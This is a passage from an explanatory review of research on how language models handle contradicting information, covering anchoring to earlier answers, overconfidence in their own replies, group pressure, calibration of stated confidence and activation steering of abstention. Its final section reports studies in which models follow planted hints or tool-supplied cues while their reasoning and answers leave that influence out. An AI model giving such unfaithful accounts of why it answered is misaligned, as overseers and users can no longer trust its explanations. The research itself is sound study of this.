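Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, found something different with Qwen3.5-27B. Ni recorded the model's answers to multiple-choice questions and a few sentences of its reasoning, then added a note from "another participant" naming a different option. Some notes included an argument. In some trials, the note came after the model's recorded reasoning and answer. The table covers questions the model answered correctly only some of the time.

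| Text before the note | Right answers lost to a bare wrong note | Right answers lost to a wrong note with a false argument | Wrong answers corrected by a bare right note | Wrong answers corrected by a right note with an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 40.2% | 80.2% | 95.0% |
| The model's own reasoning and answer | 1.9% | 20.5% | 23.3% | 71.4% |

Presenting the same text as another participant's solution protected right answers by almost exactly the same amount. The two studies may disagree because a single letter from an unknown source gives a model little information, whereas a worked solution contains reasons that it can use whoever wrote them. Ni also tried quoting only the other participant's answer, which is closer to Kumaran and colleagues' test, but too many replies were unfinished to draw a conclusion.

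The model also kept more of its wrong answers when it could see its earlier reasoning. A note giving the correct answer without an explanation fixed 80.2% of wrong answers when the reasoning was not shown and 23.3% when it was, though some of that gap existed without any note. Notes with explanations were much more effective. This is a problem for prompts that ask a model to write out its reasons before it reads a contradicting page, because those reasons can anchor the final answer even if they are unsound.

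A label saying who wrote a text has less influence on its own. Satla and Nagaraj (2026), in *Labels, Sources and Routes*, found that 40 model versions rated the same text just 0.105 points higher on a seven-point scale when told that they had written it than when told that another model had. Such a label can even make models more likely to abandon their first answer. In *Who Flips?* (2026), seven models read an argument against their answer, and telling them that the argument was their own earlier output raised their switching rate by an average of 7.1 percentage points.

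### More confidence in the same answer

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested how presenting an answer as the model's own affects its confidence when nothing contradicts the answer. They took multiple-choice questions and placed each of the four options in the conversation in turn, once as the model's own reply and once inside the user's message. They measured confidence as the probability of "true" when the model was asked whether the answer was right, as a stated percentage, and as a phrase on a scale from "very low" to "very high". The table shows how many percentage points higher confidence was when the answer appeared as the model's own.

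| Models and questions | Probability of "true" | Stated percentage | Phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six open models, multiple choice (MMLU) | 15.8 | 18.1 | 26.8 |
| Six open models, MMLU without options | 7.5 | 16.5 | 19.6 |
| Six open models, school maths (GSM8K) | 19.5 | 10.1 | 13.5 |
| Six open models, common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 9.4 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5.2, multiple choice (MMLU) | 7.6 | 11.2 | 22.2 |

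The paper's figure of "up to 26%" is the average for phrases in the top row. Individual models ranged from 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 46 for Qwen3 30B. The researchers call the effect an ownership bias and point out that sycophancy would have had the opposite effect, raising confidence in the user's answer. A visible first answer therefore affects stated confidence, as well as the token probabilities measured in the adviser experiment.

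Their remedy is to present the model's answer as the user's. After the model answers "no" to the knuckle question, the system opens a new conversation, puts the question and the answer "no" in the user's message, and asks how likely that answer is to be right. On the main question set, this lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by an average of 0.10 for the probability of "true", 0.18 for percentages and 0.26 for phrases. The remedy requires no training and only one extra call to the model.

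The design of the test partly explains the improvement in calibration. Three of the four options for each question are wrong, so anything that lowers confidence in every answer will bring it closer to accuracy. Handling a knowledge conflict requires telling right answers from wrong ones, and the evidence for that is only suggestive. The model gave a cluster of wrong answers almost no confidence when they were attributed to the user, but up to 60% when they were attributed to the model itself. The prompts for percentages also differed in wording, with one referring to "your answer" and the other to "the answer".

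Presenting the options as the user's replies reduced the models' overconfidence but did not eliminate it. Exactly one of the four options is right, so confidence in them should add up to 100%. Depending on how the researchers asked, it added up to between 198% and 315% when the options appeared as the model's replies, and to between 135% and 243% when they appeared as the user's. Most of the overconfidence probably has other causes. In a separate measurement of answer probabilities, training the models to follow instructions raised the error by 0.13, and adding the chat format raised it by a further 0.03.

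### Second answers under pressure

In 2024, researchers who asked models to reconsider their answers often found that the second answers were less accurate overall than the first. This is likely when most of the first answers are right. If a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and then changes 10% of its answers regardless of whether they are right, it loses eight right answers and corrects at most two wrong ones. Reconsidering helps only if the model is far more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one.

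Groups exert more pressure than a single doubter. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) reports that, averaged over 23 open models, a unanimous but mistaken group made a model abandon 22.8% of its correct answers to multiple-choice questions and 71.0% of those to questions it had to answer from recall. Instructions to resist the group made models lean more toward their own answers, including wrong ones that a well-informed group could have corrected, because such instructions don't indicate which side is right.

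Here, too, it made a large difference whether a model could see its first answer. In *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026), models completed statements such as "the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located is…", and then three scripted participants agreed on a wrong city. Qwen3.5-4B gave in on 8% of questions when it could see its first answer and on 89% when the transcript showed only "(answer submitted)", a much larger difference than in the adviser experiment. But Llama-3.1-8B gave in 90% of the time even when it could see its answer.

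Ni and Zou also looked inside the models that gave in. They used a technique that translates a model's internal activity into the words it is disposed to produce, and searched for the original country (Spain, in this example), which nobody had mentioned. With the first answer hidden, they found it more often than an unrelated country in all four models, by 25 to 43 percentage points. A model can thus answer "Rome" while still processing information that points to Madrid. Ni and Zou do not call this a belief, since the model can work out the country from the question alone. Still, agreement among models may overstate how far their internal processing has converged.

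Models also treat an objection to a reason as an objection to the answer. In an example from *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (2026), the rule is to choose the candidate with priority or, if none has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidate B has both. When the user withdraws B's priority, B is still the right choice because of its score. Several models that were good at changing answers when necessary often failed to keep answers that were still correct. In the knuckle case, a user might show that one study was badly designed. That weakens the case for "no", but the X-ray survey still supports that answer.

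### Confidence that rises during a debate

Facing an opponent does not always lower a model's confidence. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran 60 policy debates among ten models. After each of its three speeches, a model privately stated its chance of winning, from 0 to 100. Only one side can win, so the two sides' probabilities should add up to 100% and average 50%. If they don't, something is wrong with the estimates, whichever side a judge would pick.

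| Type of debate | After the opening | After the rebuttal | After the closing speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Identical models | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Identical models, told that their chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Identical models, statements visible to both sides | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, both sides ended by putting their chance of winning at 75% or higher. Confidence rose even in debates between identical models, where neither side could reasonably expect an advantage. One possible cause is that each model stated its chance after writing its own speech for the round but before seeing its opponent's. A rational debater would take into account that its opponent had also written a new speech.

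These results, which look like the opposite of the overreaction to advice, come from a different situation. In the advice experiment, the model saw a single letter from an adviser with a stated accuracy and had no position to defend. A debater must argue for an assigned side in every round, so its own text accumulates in the conversation. The rise in confidence is consistent with a bias toward text the model has written, but the instruction to win could also be responsible. Debaters also estimate their chance of winning, rather than the probability that a claim is true.

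Telling the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50% lowered their opening estimates by 14 points and eliminated debates in which both sides ended above 75%. However, this instruction gave the models the correct probability, which a user can seldom provide in advance in a knowledge conflict.

### Where to put the confidence question

For the knuckle page, these experiments imply that four ways of asking for confidence would measure different things. Asking immediately after the model's "no" risks ownership bias. Presenting the same "no" as the user's answer in a new conversation reduces that bias. Asking after the model has seen the page, with its first answer hidden, risks too large a drop in confidence. Leaving that answer visible adds a second error that offsets the excessive drop by an unpredictable amount. GPT-4o, for instance, remained 25 points underconfident.

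This is another reason to ask for the model's confidence before showing it the page, as a rational reconciliation requires, and to combine that confidence with the page's reliability by calculation instead of in conversation. Gemma 3 12B's confidence was almost exactly right when it saw neither its own answer nor any advice. But that confidence was measured from token probabilities, and Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested their remedy without contradicting documents, so combining the two approaches is still an extrapolation.

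If the model has to read everything in one prompt, the position of the contradiction also matters. Ni tested Qwen3.5-27B on questions it otherwise almost never missed. A bare wrong note caused errors in 21.7% of cases when it came after the question and options, and in 10.9% when it came at the end of the system message (the developer's instructions, which precede the question). Adding a false argument reversed the pattern. The error rate was then 67.2% when the note came just before the question and 40.4% when it came after the options. A web page usually contains an argument, so it should cause fewer errors if it comes after the question. This agrees with Huang and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o mini resisted false documents better when it read the question first. Tone and source also mattered. Assertive notes produced error rates 16 to 27 points higher than hedged ones, and attributing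 a note to a professor or the session's organiser instead of another participant added roughly 10 to 25 points.

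## What stated confidence measures, and whether it drives behaviour

Asking a model for its confidence before it sees a contradicting page is worthwhile only if the number is informative and affects what the model does next. Researchers have tested both conditions, but mostly with ordinary questions and no contradicting page. Their results describe the model's confidence in the answer it gives from memory, which it needs to choose rationally between that answer and the page. They don't show how a model uses that confidence once a page contradicts its answer.

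### How informative the number is

Stated confidence looked promising in 2023, when *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues) tested five chat models trained on human ratings. This training rewards the answers people prefer, so it can push a model's probabilities towards one answer even when the model is often wrong. Most of the models did not reveal token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them by asking each question ten times and taking the share of replies that gave the most common answer. They compared this estimate with the percentage the model stated, and with the probabilities it gave when asked for four guesses. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE).

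| Model and questions | Share of ten replies | One answer with a percentage | Best of four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, trivia | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.054 |
| ChatGPT, science exams | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.065 |
| ChatGPT, misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.451 | 0.389 | 0.203 |
| GPT-4, trivia | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.041 |
| GPT-4, science exams | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.056 |
| GPT-4, misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.445 | 0.350 | 0.198 |

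Stated confidence had the lower error in every row, and asking for four guesses usually helped further. Writing out reasoning first made little difference. But the errors remained large on misconceptions like the one about knuckles, where low confidence in the parametric answer would be most useful. The improvement was also mainly in calibration. On trivia and science exams, ChatGPT's stated confidence ranked its answers about as well as the share of replies did.

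*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023), the other well-known study of that year, was less encouraging. It found that models mostly reported confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five, and were right much less often than that. In one comparison, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.522 and methods based on the model's internal probabilities reached 0.605, so neither was much better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study also tried to measure confidence through contradiction, by giving the model a misleading hint, such as "I think the answer might be…", and checking whether its answer changed.

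Stated confidence still clusters near the top of the scale, at least in small models. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (Cacioli, 2026) asked seven models 524 trivia questions and told them to give a percentage confidence with each answer. On average, they reported at least 95% confidence on 91.7% of the questions, although they answered only 59% to 76% correctly. Two of the models never reported less than 50%. AUROC ranged from 0.53 to 0.68, because only the few lower ratings carried any information about whether an answer was correct. At these confidence levels, a system that used a threshold to choose between the model's answer and a page's would keep almost every answer the model gave, including the knuckle myth.

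The form of the question also affects the confidence a model states, though no form is clearly best. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), a model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain and 80% when it gave a number. Words did best on that measure, but the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured was largest for verbal phrases.

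Tian and colleagues' conclusion that stated confidence is better calibrated than token probabilities does not hold everywhere. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports that, on a hard multiple-choice test, stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy and 25 to 60 points above token-probability confidence. Gemma-3-4B answered 15.7% of the questions correctly, with a calibration error of 0.783 for stated confidence and 0.497 for token probabilities. On easier tests, the two errors were usually close, and either could be the larger. The two studies also used different models and estimated the models' probabilities differently, so they do not directly contradict each other.

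*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 open models on eight classification tasks and found little connection between the confidence a model states and the confidence measured from its token probabilities. Within a given task and model, the average correlation between the two was only 0.135. Models trained to follow instructions had a higher calibration error for stated confidence than their untuned counterparts, 0.287 against 0.191.

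Part of the problem seems to be how models turn internal information into a number. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that simple classifiers reading a small model's internal activity can separate right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8, on questions where the model's stated confidence separates them about as well as chance. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of the excess confidence to a small group of internal components that raise the stated number whether or not the answer is right. Adjusting ten components greatly improved calibration. A model that says "95%" may therefore contain better information about whether its answer is right than that number conveys.

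### Text that raises confidence without adding evidence

If a model becomes more confident after reading a page, the page may have persuaded it, but text unrelated to the question can also raise confidence.

Zhang and colleagues put short remarks before the question, such as "Your last answer was perfect", a complaint about earlier mistakes, or a sentence about discussing philosophy with a toaster. The table gives averages for three models, which rated their confidence from 0 to 10.

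| Remark before the question | Stated confidence | Correlation with token-probability confidence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Approval | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant | 8.65 | 0.18 |

The increases in stated confidence were small, but all three kinds of remark also weakened its link with token probabilities. Even criticism raised stated confidence, whereas disagreement in the adviser experiment sharply lowered token-probability confidence. The results may differ because the criticism was about earlier answers and did not support a rival answer. Telling the models to make their stated confidence reflect their token probabilities had no significant effect.

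Longer irrelevant text has a much larger effect. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed extracts from Shakespeare's plays before maths and science problems, or gave the model an unrelated problem first. Reasoning traces became up to 74% shorter, mainly because models checked less after finding a first answer. Accuracy usually fell as well. On one set of olympiad problems, Qwen3.5-27B's accuracy dropped from 74.5% to 67.8% when the extracts came first.

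To isolate the effect on confidence, the researchers took reasoning that Qwen3-32B had already written for maths problems, cut off its last 64 tokens and asked the model how confident it was. They repeated this with different text before the same reasoning. The table shows how often the model chose the highest confidence rating.

| Where the model had written the reasoning | Problem alone | 128 irrelevant tokens before it | Unrelated conversation before it | 16,000 irrelevant tokens before it |
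|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the problem alone | 62.0% | 68.0% | 78.4% | 90.4% |
| After long irrelevant text | 41.2% | 48.2% | 64.4% | 85.4% |

The reasoning is identical within each row, so better reasoning cannot explain the rise in confidence. In the first column, where the irrelevant text had been removed, the model gave a lower rating to the reasoning written after that text, which suggests that it can recognise weaker work. This difference nearly disappeared with 16,000 irrelevant tokens present. In ordinary use, the model would both write and judge its reasoning with the long text present. It would then reason less and give the top rating in 85.4% of cases, compared with 62.0% when given only the problem.

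A long web page about knuckles could have the same effect on whichever answer the model gives, even if the page's argument had no influence. The experiment used maths problems and text the model could easily recognise as irrelevant, so it is unknown how large the effect would be for a page that contradicts what the model knows. To attribute a change in confidence to a page's content, an experimenter should compare the page with an irrelevant one of the same length.

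Telling the model to check its work recovered only part of the lost accuracy. Adding "Wait, let's check everything again" to Gemma 4 31B's reasoning on the olympiad problems raised accuracy from 67.0% to 68.3% with the Shakespeare text still present and to 71.8% with it removed.

### Four tests of whether confidence controls abstention

A poorly calibrated signal can still control behaviour. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied this in four phases, using models' decisions to answer or abstain. They turned a set of difficult factual questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and gave 1,000 of them to GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter model and Qwen 80B. Newer models have since replaced all four.

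In the first phase, the models had to choose one of the four options. GPT-4o was right 63.7% of the time. The researchers recorded its confidence from token probabilities, calibrated on separate questions to an error of 0.046. In a separate prompt, they showed the model its answer and asked it to rate its confidence in words. They measured this baseline confidence before mentioning abstention, so the option to abstain could not affect the measurement.

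**Free abstention.** The second phase added a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions, answered 30.0% correctly and got 13.4% wrong. When its original confidence was 10 percentage points higher, it was about 12 points less likely to abstain. It abstained half the time at a confidence of about 77%.

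Confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty, its wording or the availability of relevant information, but it left most of the variation in abstention unexplained (the measure of fit was 0.11, where 1 is perfect). Abstention was also not very efficient, since GPT-4o gave up 33.7 percentage points of right answers to avoid 22.9 points of wrong ones. Under the scoring rule described earlier, this is worthwhile only if a wrong answer loses at least about 1.5 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 60%.

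**Activation steering.** A correlation between confidence and abstention does not establish that one causes the other. In the third phase, the researchers therefore changed Gemma's internal activity directly, a technique called activation steering:

1. They took questions from the second phase that Gemma had answered correctly and recorded its internal activity at the last token of each prompt.
2. For each question, they subtracted the model's confidence in abstaining from its confidence in its best answer.
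3. From the questions with the largest and smallest differences, they selected 25 of each, balanced so that no option number dominated.
4. They averaged the activity in each group and subtracted the low-confidence average from the high-confidence one. The result is the steering vector, a pattern of activity associated with being ready to answer.
5. While Gemma worked on 500 new questions, they added the vector to its activity at one layer, or subtracted it. They kept the change small, between 1.5% and 6% of the activity's usual size.

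Steering changed how often Gemma answered much more than it changed the accuracy of those answers. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% under the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% under the strongest push towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the low-confidence push and 53.7% with the high-confidence push. This implies that Gemma was right on about 51% of the additional questions it answered with the high-confidence push, only 8 points below its accuracy on the questions it answered with the low-confidence push.

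The researchers estimate that 67% of the effect came from shifting confidence from abstaining to the answers, and 26% from changing how much confidence the model required. The 67% figure is less informative than it seems because "confidence in abstaining" is the probability of choosing option 5, which is nearly the same as the behaviour the study set out to explain. The researchers also used that probability to build the vector. The experiment establishes that an internal state related to confidence can cause a model to answer or abstain, but it is less clear how distinct that state is from a general readiness to answer.

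**Instructed thresholds.** In the fourth phase, the prompt told the model to rate its confidence silently, answer if the rating was above a stated threshold and otherwise choose option 5. Higher thresholds led to more abstention, but the models did not apply them accurately. For GPT-4o, the threshold at which it abstained half the time was approximately

1.8 × confidence − 97.6

with both quantities in percent. A model that followed the instruction exactly would reach that point when the threshold equalled its confidence.

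| Confidence in the answer | Threshold at which an exact model abstains half the time | Threshold at which GPT-4o did |
|---|---|---|
| 63% | 63% | 16% |
| 80% | 80% | 46% |
| 100% | 100% | 82% |

Under the fitted formula, for example, GPT-4o would abstain about three times in four when its confidence is 63% and the threshold is 50%, although it should answer. Other models weighted their confidence differently, with multipliers of 0.66 for Gemma, 1.05 for DeepSeek and 1.49 for Qwen. A developer therefore cannot rely on a model to apply a threshold written in the prompt.

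Abstention also depended on the prompt's wording. GPT-4o's prompt produced few abstentions in Gemma, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. They excluded a fifth model, Llama 3.1 70B, from the analysis because it abstained on only 4% of questions in the second phase. The results therefore describe how confidence affects abstention in models that can be prompted to abstain, and do not show that every model will abstain when it is unsure.

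Stated confidence improved the prediction of abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for token probabilities. It did so despite being worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones, so it must reflect something else that is relevant to the decision to abstain.

### Confidence as readiness to stand by an answer

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, investigated what stated confidence measures. Eight models answered questions and rated their confidence without knowing that another decision would follow. Each model then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". Kumaran calculated how well the earlier confidence ratings predicted this choice and whether the answer was right.

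Across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format, stated confidence predicted commitment better than correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. The difference was about as large in reasoning models as in the others. Token-probability confidence showed no reliable difference. In the models without reasoning traces, it also separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68. Saturation also occurred in a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, which rated its confidence as 100 in more than 98% of cases on one question set.

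If stated confidence predicts a model's behaviour better than it predicts correctness, that difference alone does not prove that it measures commitment. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 90% confidence to half its answers and 60% to the rest, and withholds every answer below 75%. Its confidence perfectly predicts which answers it withholds, with an AUROC of 1. The AUROC for correctness is only 0.70, because some of the 90% answers are wrong and many of the 60% answers are right.

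Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. In the models without reasoning traces, the remainder still predicted commitment, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but it did not predict correctness (0.49). Part of stated confidence therefore seems to be related to the decision but not to whether the answer is right.

Kumaran interprets that remainder as readiness to commit, but it could also be error in the model's estimate of its own accuracy. If the model used the same mistaken estimate to rate its confidence and to decide whether to commit, the error would predict the decision but not correctness. Token probabilities are also a weaker measure of the evidence in reasoning models, where stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than they did in four of seven comparisons.

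The model's decision whether to abstain was largely predictable before it received the second prompt. In Gemma 4 31B, a classifier reading the model's internal activity just after its answer predicted this decision with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. Kumaran then isolated a pattern of activity linked to stated confidence but not to token probabilities. Using this pattern to steer the model towards low confidence increased abstention. Steering it towards high confidence had a smaller effect, possibly because Gemma seldom abstained to begin with.

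For the knuckle question, "95% sure" may therefore be a better sign that the model will give the user its "no" than that "no" is right. Kumaran's models received no new information before deciding, so the results don't show whether such a model would also keep its answer after reading a false page.

### Adding doubt or confidence to the reasoning

Kumaran did not show the models their earlier ratings, so those experiments don't reveal whether a written statement of confidence affects what the model does next. Saxena and Upadhyay tested this in *Nudgeability* (2026), using reasoning models that could either answer a question themselves or delegate by calling a tool. They let each model reason about a question, inserted either "I feel confident in my answer" or "I do not feel confident in my answer" just before the reasoning ended, and then let the model continue. Everything before the inserted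 sentence was identical, so any systematic difference between the two versions must come from that sentence.

The tests used two sets of questions. One required combining facts from supplied passages, with a tool that selected the most relevant passage. The other had yes-or-no questions and a tool for searching for evidence. Across nine open models and both sets, models delegated more often after the sentence expressing doubt, by a median of 20.6 percentage points. For two larger models accessed through their providers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and MiniMax-M3, the difference was 53 to 70 points.

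Context-Driven Decomposition had included a similar intervention, but the inserted sentence also included an instruction to trust the passage. Here the sentence expresses only confidence or doubt, so its effect is easier to interpret. Cutting the reasoning at the same point without inserting anything changed delegation by a median of 0.3 points. Inserting a neutral sentence usually had little effect too, although in one case it reduced delegation by 31.4 points.

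A useful expression of doubt would make a model delegate the questions it cannot answer. To test this, Saxena and Upadhyay had each model answer the questions without a tool. They counted a changed decision as well chosen if the model switched to delegating a question it had got wrong alone, or to answering one it had got right. They compared the share of well-chosen changes with the share expected from changing decisions at random.

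| Model and questions | More delegation after doubt than after confidence | Changed decisions that were well chosen | Difference from random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, supplied passages | 14.0 points | 58.2% | +18.8 points |
| Gemma4-E2B, supplied passages | 24.2 points | 36.9% | −7.9 points |
| Gemma4-E4B, supplied passages | 66.5 points | 29.1% | −0.4 points |
| Gemma4-31B, yes-or-no questions | 17.3 points | 44.1% | +11.1 points |
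| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, yes-or-no questions | 70.0 points | 47.7% | −1.1 points |

Among the open models, a median of 42% of the changes were well chosen, only 2 points better than random selection. A share below half is to be expected, because most changes were towards delegation and the models could usually answer the questions alone. A model that always followed the inserted sentence would score the same as random selection, because it would not be selecting which decisions to change. The most responsive models therefore did almost no better than random selection partly because they responded so strongly.

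The models had some information about their own ability. In 17 of 18 tests without an inserted sentence, they delegated more often on questions they would get wrong, though the median difference was only 5.6 points. Inserting the sentence changed many decisions, but the changes depended little on that information.

Asking a model to write down its confidence before it decides can therefore influence the decision, but the model may act on the statement whether or not it is justified. If it usually writes "95% sure", as in Cacioli's experiment, doing so could make it less willing to look for help when it needs it. Saxena and Upadhyay wrote the confidence statements themselves, however, so a statement the model produces could have a weaker effect, or one better matched to when it needs help.

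### Does asking for confidence change the answer?

Asking a model for a numerical confidence rating after it answers does not appear to change its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested this by repeating their experiment on all 30 models and eight tasks without asking for confidence. They adjusted accuracy for guessing, so that 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect.

| Models and prompt | Accuracy with a confidence request | Accuracy without it |
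|---|---|---|
| Untuned models, first prompt | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Untuned models, second prompt | 0.413 | 0.405 |
| Instruction-tuned models | 0.367 | 0.370 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. The request lowered the untuned models' average token-probability confidence from 0.617 to 0.569 or 0.596, depending on the prompt, but had no significant effect on the instruction-tuned models that people normally use.

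The confidence number came after the answer, so only the request for it could have affected the answer. The experiment does not test asking for confidence first.

A model's answers can also change while its accuracy stays the same. A request could make it lose ten right answers and correct ten wrong ones, and Zhang and colleagues do not report such changes. In the four-phase abstention study, GPT-4o kept its original preferred answer on about 82% of questions after the prompt changed to allow abstention, and preferred another of the same four options on the rest. The new prompt also included a warning to be careful, so the option to abstain may not be the cause, but small changes in instructions evidently can alter the preferred answer.

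A badly designed request can do much more damage. Cacioli also tested a prompt that listed ten confidence categories and told models to classify "the answer above" without reasoning or explanation. Five of the seven models answered fewer than 5% of the questions correctly. The prompt did not ask for an answer, and there was none above to classify, so many models probably returned only a category. Anyone adding a confidence request should check that the model still answers normally before interpreting the numbers.

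A system can improve its results by using stated confidence to choose among several answers, even if no individual answer changes. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 nano each question 16 times. A simple majority vote was right 73.1% of the time, and a vote weighted by stated confidence from 0 to 10 was right 78.3% of the time. But the prompt for the simple vote did not ask for confidence, so some of the gain could come from the request rather than the weighting. Taking a simple vote over the same 16 rated answers would show how much.

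None of these tests includes a page that contradicts the model, so they don't answer the main question about knowledge conflict. A model that doubts its answer can abstain, guess again or look for help. When it is also shown a contradicting page, it can adopt that page's answer, so lower confidence in a correct parametric answer may lead it to give a false one.

A direct test would give models the same question and page under four conditions: no confidence request, a request after the answer, a request before the answer, and an irrelevant request of equal length. It would use both right and wrong pages and count the correct answers gained and lost with each kind. Saxena and Upadhyay's results suggest that asking before the answer is most likely to make a difference. This could help a model keep a correct answer when the page is wrong, but a model that almost always reports 95% might also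 keep its own mistake when the page is right.

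## Tests of whether the explanation reports what decided the answer

A model can give a true explanation that leaves out what decided its answer. Suppose a model reads the knuckle page, keeps its answer of "no" and explains that the page cites no study, whereas an X-ray survey found no link. That argument is sensible, but the model may have kept "no" only because its earlier answer was still in the conversation, which made a large difference in the adviser experiment.

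*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how researchers traced the way Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary calculation with something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding digits and carrying. Explanations may differ from the actual process partly because many components of the network work on an answer in parallel, while a written explanation can follow only one path at a time.

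Barez and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it names all the important causes of an answer and correctly describes how they led to it. Each stated reason must also affect the answer. Suppose the model's reasoning says that a survey "found no link". If someone changes this to "found a link" and the model still answers "no", the survey was not one of its reasons.

### Planted hints

Researchers can rarely observe the causes of a large model's answer, so they often introduce a known one. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues arranged the worked examples in a prompt so that the correct option always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that letter for the next question, even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations gave reasons for the chosen option but never included the pattern.

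Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, applied this test to early reasoning models. They asked exam questions with and without a cue, such as "A Stanford Professor thinks the answer is B", and kept the cases where the cue changed the answer. A second model then judged whether the reasoning mentioned the cue's effect on the answer. Merely repeating the professor's opinion did not count. The table shows how often the reasoning mentioned this effect.

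| Cue | Qwen (QwQ) | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | DeepSeek-R1 | Best model without reasoning training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 47% | 68% | 59% | 13% |
| Long argument for one option | 16% | 47% | 34% | 2% |
| Different answer planted as the model's own | 10% | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?" | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% | near 0% |

The reasoning models disclosed the professor's influence much more often, but the other cues are closer to a knowledge conflict, because a page that contradicts what a model knows usually contains an argument, and a user's challenge contradicts the model without giving evidence. When such a challenge changed the models' answers, their explanations almost never mentioned it.

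A larger study, *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint, all pointing to wrong answers. The models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of these cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Among the six kinds of hint, the rate was lowest, at 35.5%, when the prompt included a claim that the model had chosen the answer itself in a previous conversation.

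Young also compared the models' thinking text with their visible answers and found that the models acknowledged the hint in about 87.5% of the thinking texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Both figures come from a keyword search, which is a looser test than the judge's. A follow-up paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), sorted 10,506 cases in which models had followed a hint. Keywords appeared only in the thinking text in 55.4% of cases, in both in 32.4%, in neither in 11.8% and only in the answer in 0.5%.

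The direction of this gap is clear, but its size is hard to interpret. Thinking texts often run to thousands of tokens, so they are more likely to contain a keyword such as "consistent" or "source" for unrelated reasons. The prompt required models to select exactly one answer but not to justify it to a user, so a short reply that omits the hint is not necessarily concealment. Still, Luo and colleagues found that justifications written for users also sometimes left out a conflict that the model had identified in its reasoning.

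A model can also mention a hint without admitting that the hint decided its answer. When the hint was a professor's opinion, a keyword appeared somewhere in 97.6% of cases, but the judge accepted only 53.9%. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), three ways of scoring the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates of 69.7%, 74.4% and 82.6%. For Qwen3.5-27B, the rate varied by 30.6 percentage points depending on the method.

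In a knowledge conflict, the contradicting text often comes from a search tool, and models seem less likely to acknowledge the influence of text that arrives this way. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (Gema, Rajani and colleagues, August 2026) tested 15 open models on questions such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees. The researchers added text that revealed a preference, such as a political leaning, and placed the same text either in the user's message or in a tool's result. All 15 models followed the preference without recording that decision more often when the text came from the tool, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

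Telling models to name each source and explain how it shaped the answer did not reliably help. It narrowed the difference in seven models and widened it in four. In four of the seven, it did so mainly by making the models less open about text in the user's message. These cues concerned preferences, so the results may not apply to a page that states false facts.

### When an explanation leaves out a cause

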